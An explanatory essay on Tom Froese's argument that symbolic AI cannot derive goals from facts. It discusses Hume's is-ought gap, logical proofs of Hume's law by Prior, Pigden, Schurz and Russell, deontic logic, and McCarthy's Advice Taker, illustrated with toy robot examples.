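# Can symbolic AI derive goals from facts?

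## The argument and the ideas behind it

Symbolic AI is the approach to artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as explicit, readable statements and manipulates them by formal rules. It is also called classical AI or GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI". It dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, and its programs proved theorems, suggested diagnoses and planned the movements of robots. Most statements in such a program are factual representations, which describe how things are but not what anyone should do about it. A system that acts also needs goals, meaning states that its processes serve to bring about, which raises the question of where those goals come from.

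The cognitive scientist Tom Froese has argued that a symbolic system cannot derive goals from its facts. He starts from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers call this missing step the is-ought gap. Froese thinks symbolic AI has the same gap, and he treats three difficulties as symptoms of it: the frame problem (how a program can find what is relevant without checking everything), the symbol grounding problem (how symbols could mean something to the system itself) and the Chinese room (John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language).

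Froese heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan. His OIST profile page, *Tom Froese*, places his research in the embodied and enactive tradition, which starts from living bodies and their surroundings rather than from stored descriptions, as symbolic AI does. Karmaza (2011) writes in *Wprowadzenie*, an introduction to Froese's work in the journal *Avant*, that Froese first explored cybernetics and computational methods, then turned to the enactive approach in search of a better theory of life and mind.

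### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, stated the assumption behind symbolic AI, that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Froese, 2007, *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*). Such a system is a machine that holds symbols, joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, alter, copy and delete expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, such as voltages in a memory chip. "Sufficient" means that a large enough machine of this kind, with the right organisation, will act intelligently. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a machine of this kind. Newell and Simon offered this as a hypothesis to be tested empirically.

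Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapted to its environment. Ends are therefore part of what the machine is supposed to achieve, but the description of the machine itself mentions only symbols, expressions and processes. Their definition does not specify how the machine acquires its ends.

A toy case makes the gap easy to see. Suppose a household robot stores these four statements:

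```
Plant(fern)
Dry(fern)
For every x: if Plant(x) and Dry(x) and not Watered(x), then Dies(x)
CanWater(robot, fern)
```

An inference program puts "fern" in place of x in the third line. It finds Plant(fern) and Dry(fern) among the stored statements, so it can drop those two conditions, leaving the new statement "if not Watered(fern), then Dies(fern)". The robot now has information that nobody typed in, namely that the fern dies unless someone waters it. It still has no statement that it should water the fern or that a dead fern would be bad.

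A programmer can easily add a line about what ought to happen. It might be a goal, such as keeping the fern alive, or a general rule: if a plant will die without water and the robot can water it, then the robot ought to water it. Such a rule is called a bridge principle because it links factual statements to ought statements. With this rule, the program can derive "the robot ought to water the fern" in a couple of steps. Froese's argument is about whether the program could have reached that conclusion from the original four lines alone.

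A person reads the string "Dry" in the four lines as a remark about soil, but the inference rules would work the same way if "P7" replaced it throughout. So someone might also ask what makes it correct to read "Dry" as being about dry soil and not about anything else.

### Hume's two claims

Two claims in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) bear on the robot. They are easy to confuse, but they come from different books of the *Treatise*.

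The is-ought claim closes the first section of Book 3. Hume reports that in every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, about God or about human affairs, and then switches from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought". Hume wants an explanation of how the new relation can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Scholars disagree about whether he thought that nobody could supply the explanation or only that nobody had. The stronger reading, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises, is called "Hume's law".

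The motivation claim comes from Book 2, part 3, section 3, which is about what makes people act. According to Hume, reason can compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects, but neither activity moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and if he did not care about the debt, the arithmetic would not make him do anything. Psyche's *Neuroscience is still catching up to Hume's take on emotions* quotes Hume's famous conclusion: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Hume adds that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false, and reason therefore cannot contradict it. People call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work. Apart from those two cases, Hume says, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction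 of the world to a scratched finger.

The is-ought claim is about which sentences follow from others, and it could be true even if nobody ever acted. The motivation claim is about what causes action. It could be true even if ought statements did follow from facts, because a person might work out what she ought to do and remain unmoved. A philosopher can also accept the is-ought claim and reject the motivation claim, for example by holding that people grasp moral truths directly, without inferring them from facts, and that grasping one is enough to make a person act.

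Under the is-ought claim, the sentence "the robot ought to water the fern" does not follow from the four stored lines. By analogy with the motivation claim, the robot would stand still even if that sentence were in its memory, unless some mechanism connected the sentence to its motors.

Hume is partly to blame for the confusion. Earlier in the same section of Book 3, he uses the motivation claim as a premise. He argues that morals move people to act and reason alone does not, so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. Readers can easily mistake the is-ought paragraph, a few pages later, for a continuation of that argument.

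### Froese's argument

Froese made the connection to AI in a 2009 article, "Hume and the enactive approach to mind". The article is mainly about Hume, and Karmaza describes it as a comparison of his philosophy of mind with the computational, embodied and enactive schools of cognitive science. Froese states the argument about AI most compactly in his 2020 lecture slides, *Overcoming the Limits of AI by Empowering the Human Mind*, where he cites the 2009 article for the claim that the root problem of symbolic AI is an "in principle failure" to "logically determine what ought to be meant or ..." from what is fact and what is true.

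The slides base this on Hume's law, which Froese words as "No amount of descriptive facts can force a normative choice." The supporting quotation directly underneath is the passage about the scratched finger. That passage belongs to the motivation claim, so the slide combines Hume's two claims. Froese had done much the same nine years earlier, though he gave the gap a double name then, calling it a "fact-value (and reason-action) gap" in an interview with Karmaza, Nowakowski and Wachowski (2011) in *Hume*.

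Froese gave his fullest account of how the argument applies to action in the interview with Karmaza and colleagues. Reason alone can inform us, he said, but it cannot determine how we respond, because choosing one course over another depends on values, which logic does not supply. He found a more elaborate version of this idea in the French philosopher Jacques Derrida: if reasoning fixed the outcome of a choice in advance, it would not be a choice, and it would make no sense to hold anyone responsible for it. Cognitive science, he said, tried to avoid Hume's gap "by turning values into facts and reason into mechanism". He took this to be the essence of the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a form of computation. In his view the attempt failed, and the gap reappeared when traditional AI could not build a robot capable of effective action, a failure he linked to the frame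 problem.

The longer 2020 list of symptoms adds the Chinese room, the symbol grounding problem and the objections of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised symbolic AI since its early days. The argument now covers meaning as well as action, which is why the slides have "meant or done". Much of the material on meaning was already in Froese's earlier work, including a regress argument by Dreyfus that Froese reported in 2007. Facts and rules mean nothing by themselves, so a system has to assign them relevance. A symbolic system can do so only by adding statements about what is relevant, which are more facts that need relevance assigned to them. For the robot, a fifth line such as Important(Dry(fern)) would be another string for the inference rules to manipulate.

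In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) treat the Chinese room, the frame problem, the grounding problem and Dreyfus's objections as variations on a single question: how can an engineer design a system so that relevant features of the world are significant to the system itself, and not only to the people who built it or watch it? This question is about whose point of view things matter from. It doesn't involve Hume's gap, which is a thesis about what follows from what. Anyone who treats the two as one problem needs a reason to think that a system to which things mattered would thereby have norms (standards by which actions, goals or uses of symbols can be right or wrong).

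Froese has been more cautious in some places than the phrase "in principle" suggests. In 2007 he held that no a priori argument could force a believer in symbolic AI to accept Dreyfus's criticisms, because each side starts from premises the other is free to reject. He called this a stalemate that only empirical work could break. In *Breathing new life into cognitive science* (2011), he wrote that his laptop processes inputs and calculates outputs although these events mean nothing to it, and that it cannot even care about its lack of understanding. On the same page he allowed that the right kind of algorithm might eventually solve the problem of meaning. He took a harder line in that year's interview. When critics told him that the symbol grounding problem could now be solved, he replied that they had missed his point, because the problem arises from a mistaken picture of the mind and will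 disappear along with that picture.

The scope of his criticism also varies. He attributes the failure to GOFAI in the slides, but in the 2007 paper he counts most work on neural networks as part of the same orthodoxy, because it still treats thinking as converting inputs into outputs inside the head. Froese and Ziemke likewise apply their label "computationalist AI" to much work that uses no readable symbols. Hume's law does not obviously apply to such work, since the law is about statements and a neural network may contain none.

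### The argument in steps

Froese nowhere sets the argument out premise by premise. The following version is valid, and it needs several premises that he leaves unstated.

1. A symbolic AI system has only factual representations to work with, together with formal rules for drawing consequences from them. This premise is supplied, though Froese's talk of "what is fact and what is true" seems to take it for granted.
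2. "No amount of descriptive facts can force a normative choice." These are Froese's words.
3. To do something, as opposed to merely moving, is normative, because an activity "can succeed or fail with respect to certain evaluative criteria". The quoted words are again his. His contrast is between a person listening and the earth moving: the listener can fail at what she is doing, and the earth cannot.
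4. To mean something is normative as well, because an agent can apply a symbol correctly or incorrectly. This is supplied. The words "ought to be meant" require it, but the slides contain no argument for it.
5. The norms have to be the system's own. Norms that exist only for the designer or an onlooker do not count. This is supplied, and it is close to what Froese and Ziemke write about significance for the system itself.
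6. A symbolic system could come to have norms of its own only by drawing them as consequences from what it represents. This is supplied.
7. Therefore a symbolic AI system cannot, even in principle, settle what it ought to do or what its symbols ought to mean. This is Froese's conclusion, nearly in his own words.

Acting and meaning something both require norms, and the norms must be the system's own. If the system can acquire norms only by deriving them, and has only facts to derive them from, then it cannot acquire any, because by Hume's law norms cannot be derived from facts alone.

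If the programmer adds a line that makes the fern's survival a goal, premise 1 is no longer true of the robot, because one of its representations is not purely factual. A defender of the argument can answer with premise 5, saying that the goal belongs to the programmer and the robot is only a means of carrying it out. An opponent may reply that people also get many of their goals from parents, teachers and genes, and still call them their own. Or the opponent may challenge premise 6, arguing that a machine might acquire norms through the way it operates, without inferring them. Hume's law does not help resolve either dispute, because it concerns inference, and the disputes are about whose goal it is and how a machine could come to have norms.

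Even if the conclusion is true, Froese's claim about symptoms does not follow from it. Showing that the frame problem and the Chinese room result from it would require a separate argument for each.

### What "derive a goal" can mean

The argument also depends on the word "determine", which Froese uses in more than one way. The slides describe a failure to "logically determine". In the interview, Froese says that reason cannot determine "how we actually respond", which is a remark about causes. Derrida's point about responsibility is closer to a remark about justification. The verb "derive" is ambiguous in the same way. To say that a system derives a goal from facts can mean that the facts logically entail the goal, that they cause the system to adopt it, or that they justify it.

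*The facts entail the goal.* There is no possible situation in which the factual statements are all true and the statement of the goal is false. Strictly, only a statement can follow from other statements, so the facts would have to entail something like "the robot ought to water the fern".

*Processing the facts causes the goal.* Taking in the facts makes the system's processes begin to work towards some state. If the robot's program starts the watering routine whenever a line of the form Dry(x) appears, then storing Dry(fern) causes the robot to have a goal without the robot inferring that anything ought to be done.

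*The facts justify the goal.* On this reading, the facts are good reasons for adopting the goal. Reasons can support a conclusion without entailing it, as a high thermometer reading supports the belief that a patient has a fever even though thermometers sometimes break. So the fact that the fern will die might count in favour of watering it, whether or not any ought statement follows logically.

The cause of an action and the justification for it can each exist without the other. A programming error might cause the robot to pour water on the television, though nothing would justify that. The facts might also justify watering the fern even when the robot is switched off and has no goals.

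"Ought" is also ambiguous. The *instrumental ought* concerns what an agent should do given an end it already has. If the robot's end is to keep the fern alive, it ought to water it. The *moral ought* is supposed to hold whatever the agent wants. If a neighbour has promised the owner to look after the fern, he ought to water it even if he doesn't want to. The *ought of correct meaning* concerns the use of symbols. If "Dry" means dry, the robot ought to store Dry(fern) when the soil is dry, and it makes a mistake if it stores that line because of a loose wire in its moisture sensor.

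Froese's phrase "meant or done" includes the ought of correct meaning, and "done" could refer to either the instrumental ought or the moral one. Combining these three oughts with the three senses of "derive" gives nine possible versions of the argument. They differ greatly in strength, as the example of the robot and its fern shows.

If the argument is about entailment and the moral ought, its thesis is that no list of facts about soil, ferns and promises entails that anyone morally ought to water the plant. This is an instance of Hume's law. The argument is most secure on this reading, but it also reveals the least about machines, because a human who reasons from the same list is in the same position. If this were all the argument showed, it would give no reason to think worse of symbolic AI than of people.

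Pairing causation with the instrumental ought gives a very different thesis, that no processing of facts could ever result in a robot that has a goal and takes suitable means to it. The watering instruction, a single line of code, refutes this if "goal" has its plain sense of a state that a system's processes serve to bring about. To save the thesis, a defender has to insist that the goal be the robot's own, and the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 5 and hardly on Hume.

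It is harder to assess whether facts can entail an instrumental ought. Suppose the robot's memory also states that it has the end of keeping the fern alive, which is a fact about the robot. If "the robot ought to water the fern" means only that watering is necessary for that end, then it is another factual statement, and this fact and the others may well entail it. If it means that the robot would be at fault for not taking the necessary means, then the inference needs a bridge principle that agents should take the means to their ends, and Hume's law applies again.

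Hume's text gives little guidance on justification or the "ought" of correct meaning. The question is whether facts about the robot's sensor, its wiring and its builders' purposes are good enough reasons to hold that "Dry" is about dry soil. If they are, the line that the loose wire produced is an error. Otherwise, "Dry" might just as well be about whatever state the sensor is in, and the robot has made no mistake.

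## What logic proves about inferring an ought from facts

If "derive" means "entail", the central premise of Froese's argument has a short proof. Imagine a lifeguard robot at a swimming pool with three lines in its memory:

```
Drowning(child)
CanReach(robot, child)
For every x: if Drowning(x) and not Rescued(x), then Dies(x)
```

The candidate conclusion is Ought(robot, rescue), read as "the robot ought to rescue the child". It follows from the three lines only if it is true under every interpretation that makes all three lines true. An interpretation assigns an object to each name and an extension, the set of things a predicate is true of, to each predicate. The extension of "Drowning" is a set of people, and the extension of "Ought" is a set of pairs, each containing an agent and an action that the agent ought to perform.

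In any interpretation that makes the three lines true, we can change only the extension of "Ought", emptying it so that nobody ought to do anything. The three lines remain true because "Ought" does not occur in them, but the conclusion is false, so it does not follow from them. "It is not the case that the robot ought to rescue the child" doesn't follow either, because filling the extension with every possible pair makes that sentence false while the three lines remain true.

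The same change works for any number of lines on any subject, as long as they are consistent (anything follows from a contradiction) and don't contain the word "Ought". The engineers could add the child's age, the depth of the water, all of human physiology and a full description of the parents' grief, and a theorem prover that draws only valid conclusions would still never print the "Ought" line, however long it ran.

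The proof assumes that "Ought" is ordinary vocabulary, whose extension can vary as freely as that of "Drowning", rather than a logical word like "not", whose meaning stays fixed. It also covers only a simple conclusion and its negation. Conclusions containing "either" or "if" are harder to handle.

### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, who had defended Hume's law as a young man, published a set of counterexamples to it. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, the philosopher Charles Pigden (2025) reduces them to two arguments. The first starts from the premise that the English drink tea and concludes that either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The second starts from two premises, that the English do not drink tea and that either they drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and concludes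 that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid and both contain the either-or sentence, so Hume's law seems to fail whether or not that sentence is moral. If it is, the one-premise argument goes from a fact about tea to a moral conclusion. If it isn't, the two-premise argument goes from two non-moral sentences to a moral conclusion.

Interpreting "Ought" so that it applies to nothing does not show that the one-premise argument is invalid, because the part about tea keeps the conclusion true. Similarly, the robot can validly infer "either the child is drowning or the robot ought to whistle" from Drowning(child).

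Some logicians reject the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", but this doesn't avoid the problem. In *A Farewell to Fragility*, the logician Lloyd Humberstone gives a version of the argument that doesn't use this step and instead assumes that the negation of a factual sentence is always factual. The either-or sentence follows from a fact, so Hume's law makes it factual, and its negation is factual too. That negation entails "it is not the case that New Zealanders ought to be shot", so this sentence must also be factual, and so must its negation. But the negation of this sentence entails that New Zealanders ought to be shot.

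Prior's colleague J. M. Shorter replied that such oughts are useless to anyone deciding what to do. That seems right, but Pigden observes in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that Shorter had no proof that every counterexample would be useless in this way. Later theorems were meant to supply one.

### Pigden's theorem and the hedgehogs

Pigden's own repair, first published in 1989, starts from the observation that the one-premise tea argument doesn't depend on anything about duty. "The English drink tea, so either they drink tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" is just as valid. Pigden calls an expression in the conclusion of a valid argument *vacuous* if any other expression of the same grammatical type could replace it there and leave the argument valid. He proves that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some", a non-logical expression can occur non-vacuously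 in a valid argument's conclusion only if it also occurs in the premises. The "ought" in the conclusion of the two-premise tea argument is not vacuous, but one of the premises already contains it.

The theorem holds for any vocabulary that is absent from the premises. Without a premise that mentions hedgehogs, you can't deduce a non-vacuous conclusion about hedgehogs, yet nobody infers from this that hedgehogs belong to a separate realm or that there are no facts about them. Pigden therefore regards Hume's law as true but trivial. It is one instance of the principle that a valid deduction adds no substantive content to its premises, and it doesn't support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings or prescribe actions rather than state facts.

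This weakens Hume's law as an argument against symbolic AI in particular. A robot that waters plants cannot deduce anything substantive about dryness either until it has a line containing "Dry", which in practice a moisture sensor supplies. A defender of Froese needs to show that nothing could supply lines about what the robot ought to do in a comparable way, and the theorem does not help show this.

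Pigden's result depends on "ought" not being a logical word. Most systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, contain the principle that nobody is obliged both to do something and not to do it. If that is a truth of logic, it follows from any premises, including purely factual ones, and its "ought" is not vacuous, because replacing it with "possibly" makes the principle false. Pigden replies that the principle is not a truth of logic. Orestes was obliged to kill his mother, because she had murdered his father, and obliged not to, because she was his mother. The story needn't be true, or even morally correct, because a truth of logic shouldn't have conceivable exceptions.

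Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, thinks this defines logic too narrowly. "Possibly p" follows from "p", even though the word "possibly" isn't in the premise. Anyone who shares her view needs a version of Hume's law that still holds when logic includes rules for "ought".

### Ideal worlds

Deontic logic usually treats "ought" as an operator on whole sentences and writes Op for "it ought to be the case that p". Its standard models contain a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be), some of them designated as ideal. Op is true if p is true in every ideal world. "Necessarily p" is true if p is true in every world, and "possibly p" is true if p is true in at least one.

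Two possible worlds are enough to show that the facts about a drowning child don't entail that a robot ought to rescue it. The child is drowning in both worlds, but the robot stays where it is in the actual world and pulls the child out in the other. The robot ought to rescue the child if the second world is the only ideal one, and has no such obligation if the actual world is the only ideal one. Changing which world is ideal changes neither the facts in either world nor what is possible, so "the robot can rescue the child" is true in both cases.

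The philosopher Gerhard Schurz used this framework in 1997 to prove a theorem for a very wide range of logics that combine necessity and obligation. As Pigden explains it, any conclusion containing "ought" that follows from consistent ought-free premises is *ought-irrelevant*, meaning that everything inside the scope of the "ought" could be replaced, even by its opposite, without making the argument invalid. For example, "The English drink tea" entails "Either the English drink tea or New Zealanders ought not to be shot", but it also entails the same sentence with "ought to be shot". So if the robot's facts entailed that it ought to rescue the child, they would also entail that it ought not to, and no consistent set of ordinary facts entails both.

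Schurz's theorem applies only to logics without bridge principles. He counts as a bridge principle any axiom scheme in which the same sentence letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of an "ought", such as "If p, then it ought to be that p". *Is, Ought, and Cut* (Gratzl and Pavlović, 2023) proves a companion result by another method. In a range of deontic logics, no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises, and no purely descriptive conclusion follows non-trivially from purely normative ones.

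Pigden and Schurz disagree about what their theorems show. If "ought" is a logical operator, the barrier depends on how that operator works, and the comparison with hedgehogs no longer explains it. Pigden concedes that this might help the non-cognitivist, who could argue that the truth of an ought depends on ideal worlds, not the actual one, because moral judgements are meant to change the world rather than describe it. He dislikes this argument, and he attacks deontic logic partly to block it.

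### Barriers of other kinds

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that Prior's argument also works against principles that hardly anybody disputes, such as that statements about particular things never entail a universal statement, and that statements about the past never entail a statement about the future. "Either the English drank tea last year or the robot's battery will fail tomorrow" raises the same problem for the second principle as Prior's sentence does for Hume's law. Restall and Russell looked for one repair that would work for all these principles.

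They call a sentence descriptive if changing which worlds are ideal can never turn it from true to false. They call it normative if it is *fragile*, meaning that every model in which it is true can be turned into one in which it is false, either by changing which worlds are ideal or by adding new worlds. They prove that no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. Prior's either-or sentence is no counterexample because it is neither descriptive nor normative. It isn't descriptive, because changing which worlds are ideal can make it false when the English do not drink tea. When they do drink tea, neither that change nor adding new worlds can make it false, so it isn't fragile.

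Too many other sentences fall into this middle category. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, points out that "every citizen ought to vote" is one of them. Another is "if the child is drowning, the robot ought to rescue it", which is the sort of rule the lifeguard robot lacks. The 2010 theorem leaves open whether facts could entail such a rule. Vranas also found a counterexample for languages that can express necessity. If something is true in every possible world, it is true in every ideal one, so "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

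Russell later replaced fragility with a weaker condition. A sentence is now normative if it is *breakable*, meaning that it is true in at least one model where a change of ideal worlds would make it false. Every other sentence is descriptive. Her theorem, which also appears in her 2023 book, is that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model of the premises, the conclusion stays true under every change of ideal worlds. To prove it, suppose that the exception does not apply. Then some model of the premises has a variant, differing only in its ideal worlds, where the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true in the variant, which is therefore a counterexample to the entailment.

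The rule about the drowning child now correctly counts as normative. The one-premise tea argument falls under the exception because its conclusion stays true under any change of ideal worlds, as long as the English drink tea. The two-premise argument is not a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are normative. In *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, Campbell Brown also distinguishes judging the premises together from judging them one at a time, and argues that the one-at-a-time version of the law is either false or trivial. Humberstone objects that judging premises together changes the thesis Prior was attacking.

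The "unless" clause also deserves some suspicion. If descriptive premises entail a conclusion, changing the ideal worlds leaves the premises true, and so the conclusion too, which means the clause applies. The exceptions are exactly the valid arguments from facts to norms, so the theorem comes close to ruling out only the invalid ones. Russell's reply to the charge of triviality, which Humberstone quotes, is that Hume's law was always a simple, intuitive principle, so a simple proof is no embarrassment. The theorem also shows what the exceptions have in common, which is that once the facts are fixed, the choice of ideal worlds cannot affect whether the conclusion is true. In the case of the drowning child, that choice plainly does affect it.

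Russell's approach supports Pigden's deflationary conclusion without his restrictions on logic. The past doesn't entail statements about the future, but nobody thinks this alone makes those statements non-factual. Russell adds a barrier for sentences with words like "I" and "here", which robots routinely face. A complete third-person map of the pool doesn't entail "I am at the deep end", so the robot also needs some way to find its own position on the map.

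### Definitions

All these results concern premises in which "ought", if it occurs at all, does not affect what follows. Suppose, though, that the engineers define "the robot ought to do A" as "A would prevent a death" and add this definition as a fourth line. Together with the fact that rescuing the child would prevent a death, it entails that the robot ought to rescue the child. This is consistent with the theorems, because the conclusion now depends on a premise containing "ought". But if the definition is correct, the new line only records what a word means, as "bachelors have no wives" does. Philosophers call such a line an analytic bridge principle. As Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* explains, the fact that logic alone cannot reach a moral conclusion does not show that logic plus definitions cannot. John Searle looked for a link of this kind in the meaning of promising, and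 Alan Gewirth in the concept of action.

Pigden points out that Hume himself defines virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation" and then treats it as a plain matter of fact which qualities do so. On this reading, Hume's law is only about logic, and Hume thought that an ought could be inferred from facts with the help of definitions.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that no such definition could be right. His open question argument, from 1903, is about the word "good", but it also applies to "ought". If "good" meant "pleasant", nobody who understood both words could sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, just as nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, so the two words differ in meaning. Moore expected every other factual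 definition of "good" to fail in the same way. The lifeguard robot's fourth line looks vulnerable to this argument, since one can sensibly ask whether a robot ought always to do what would prevent a death.

That objection is strong against crude definitions but weaker against such definitions in general. William Frankena complained in 1939 that calling every such definition a fallacy assumes what needs proving. A correct definition of a difficult concept may also surprise people who use the word competently, so the question could feel open even when the word's meaning settles the answer. Two words can also differ in meaning yet refer to the same thing. Pigden notes that water is H2O, although learning this took a major discovery and not just reflection on the word "water". Moore therefore did not rule out that being what one ought to do is identical with some natural property. The psychologist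 Mark Bickhard goes further and rejects the assumption that new terms must be introduced by explicit definition.

The comparison with water helps the robot less than it might seem to, because if the identity is a discovery and not a matter of meaning, the robot cannot derive it from definitions. The robot needs the identity as a further premise, and somebody needs a reason to add it.

### Ought implies can

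Among bridge principles that are not definitions, the most plausible is that "ought" implies "can": if the robot ought to rescue the child, then it can. By contraposition, the robot can infer a conclusion about obligation from a fact. If the child is behind a locked gate that the robot cannot open, then it is not the case that the robot ought to rescue the child. George Mavrodes offered this kind of inference as a counterexample to Hume's law in 1964.

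Russell considers denying that the inference is valid, that its conclusion is normative, or that its premise is factual. She rejects all three options and accepts the counterexample as one of the exceptions her theorem allows. If no possible world contains a rescue, then no ideal world does either, whichever worlds are ideal. Treating denials of obligation as non-normative wouldn't solve the problem, because the same reasoning shows that whatever is necessary is permitted, and that principle contains no denial.

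"Ought implies can" is nearly useless as a source of goals, because it can only release the robot from duties. Its companion principle is that whatever must be the case ought to be. Schurz proved that when both principles are added to the logic, facts entail that something ought to happen only if they also entail that it does happen. The robot could therefore deduce that it ought to rescue the child only if it could already deduce that it will. In the usual systems, the companion principle is equivalent to a rule about necessary means: if the robot ought to rescue the child, and rescuing the child requires entering the water, then the robot ought to enter the water. This rule is useful, but it derives an ought only from another ought.

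Stronger bridge principles would give the robot real duties, but they are harder to defend. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) consider the catch-all premise that "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values", which would turn any survey of human behaviour into a list of instructions. They reject it because people regularly cheat and whole societies have practised slavery. Logic offers little help in choosing among such principles. Richard Heck (2011) makes this point about the crudest of them, "if p, then it ought to be that p". Logicians can study systems with and without this axiom, but that work is unlikely to settle whether to accept it.

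### The Anderson-Kanger reduction

In the 1950s the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to do without a separate "ought" operator. Anderson added a single constant, here written V, for "there has been a violation". Kanger's constant stood for the opposite, that all normative demands are met. In Anderson's version the definition is:

```
It ought to be that p   =   Necessarily, if not p, then V
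```

On this definition, the robot ought to rescue the child if it can't possibly leave the child unrescued without a violation. If we also assume that a world without violations is possible, the familiar principles of deontic logic follow from the ordinary logic of necessity. One such principle is that it can't be true both that the robot ought to rescue the child and that it ought not to. If both were true, there would be a violation whatever the robot did, which contradicts the assumption.

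Whether this reduces "ought" to a factual "must" depends on what V means. Humberstone describes V, Anderson's constant, as true in exactly the worlds where somebody has violated at least one obligation, so the worlds without V are the ideal worlds. If V means that somebody has broken a norm, it is a normative term. The proof about the drowning child then applies to it unchanged, because V does not occur in the robot's facts and its truth can vary from world to world while those facts stay true.

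Alternatively, V could stand for something factual, such as a penalty counter going up. The robot can discover by ordinary means that leaving the child in the water always raises the counter, and deduce that it "ought" to rescue the child. The derivation is sound, but Moore's question remains open, because if the counter went up with each rescue instead, the robot could deduce just as validly that it "ought" to leave the child in the water.

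### Default and inductive reasoning

The theorems so far concern conclusions that the premises guarantee, but much of symbolic AI uses looser rules. In default reasoning, a program draws provisional conclusions and withdraws them if new information defeats them. For example, it assumes that a bird can fly until it is told that the bird is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because adding premises can remove conclusions. Pigden concedes in a note that his theorem would fail for one non-monotonic logic designed to handle conflicting norms, though he thinks Schurz's theorem might still hold.

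A very common default shows how it can fail. Many databases, and programs in the logic-programming language Prolog, treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it. Given the three lines about the drowning child, such a program cannot derive Ought(robot, rescue), so it concludes that the robot has no obligation to rescue the child. If "may" means "is not obliged to do otherwise", it can also conclude that the robot may stay where it is. These are substantive conclusions about what the robot ought to do, drawn from premises that don't mention obligation. The proof at the start of the section no longer rules them out, because the default allows only interpretations in which the extension of "Ought" is as small as the premises permit, so that extension can no longer be filled up.

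This conclusion comes from a policy of assuming there is no obligation unless one is stated, so it would be odd to call it a discovery about ethics. An engineer could just as easily have chosen a policy of rescuing whenever nothing forbids it, and the facts about the child do not favour either policy. The same goes for a default such as "if someone is drowning and there is no sign to the contrary, the robot ought to rescue them", which is a bridge principle with exceptions. Pigden's complaint about deontic logic also applies here: contentious principles belong among the premises, where people can see them, and not in the logic itself.

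Inductive reasoning poses a harder problem for Froese. No record of past battery failures entails that the robot's battery will fail next week, and the barrier between past and future is as strict as Hume's law. The record may still give the robot excellent reason to expect the failure. Similarly, facts might justify an ought even though they do not entail one, so the theorems do not settle the version of Froese's argument that is about justification.

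The comparison is fairly exact for a program that reasons with probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to "the robot ought to rescue the child" given that the child is drowning. When its camera detects a drowning child, its confidence in that statement rises to about 95%. The program already contained the link between drowning and duty, which works as a probabilistic bridge principle. But it also needs prior assumptions of this kind to predict how its battery will behave.

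The program can correct its assumptions about the battery by checking whether the battery fails, but it is much less clear what observation would correct a mistaken assumption about duty. One answer is to use people's considered moral judgements as the data. Kim and colleagues describe a system by Anderson and Anderson that does this with inductive logic programming, a symbolic method that looks for general rules to fit a set of examples. Its examples were cases in which professional ethicists had said which action was preferable. Such a system can arrive at a general principle that nobody programmed into it, but it starts from judgements about what ought to be done. Kim and colleagues add that ethicists notoriously disagree, so a program trained on different experts might well arrive at a different principle.

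## Where a symbolic program gets its goals

An engineer can give a program a goal without contradicting these proofs, and in most symbolic programs the line that does this is easy to find. Deleting that line shows how much the rest of the program can do without a goal.

### The Advice Taker

John McCarthy proposed one of the earliest designs, the Advice Taker, in the late 1950s. People would instruct it by making statements, and it would deduce what to do. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) explained the idea with an example he had not yet programmed. A man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is also at home, so the solution is to walk to the car and drive.

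McCarthy lists sixteen premises. Most of them are facts or general rules about travel: the desk is at home, the home and the airport are in the same county, people can walk around the home and drive around the county, and someone who has gone to a place is at that place. Two of the premises do a different job:

```
want(at(I, airport))
x, canachult(x, prog(y,z), w), want(w) → do(y)
```

The "want" premise states the goal. In the longer line, prog(y,z) means doing y and then z, and "canachult" means that a course of action is possible in a given situation and ultimately brings about a given result. The whole rule reads: if x is the case, doing y and then z would ultimately bring about w, and w is wanted, then do y.

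The program deduces eight propositions from these premises. The first seven lead up to the conclusion that someone at the desk can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving. The eighth is the command do(go(desk, car, walking)), and the program executes any command it deduces.

If we delete the "want" premise, the first seven propositions still follow. The program can prove there is a way to get to the airport, but it can't derive the command to set off.

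A working Advice Taker would lose more without the "want" statement. At the start, the program's main list contains only that statement, which the program uses to look up everything else. The rules about travel are in a file on wanting to be somewhere, along with an instruction to find out where the traveller is. Without the "want" statement, the program would never collect the premises, so it wouldn't reach even the first proposition.

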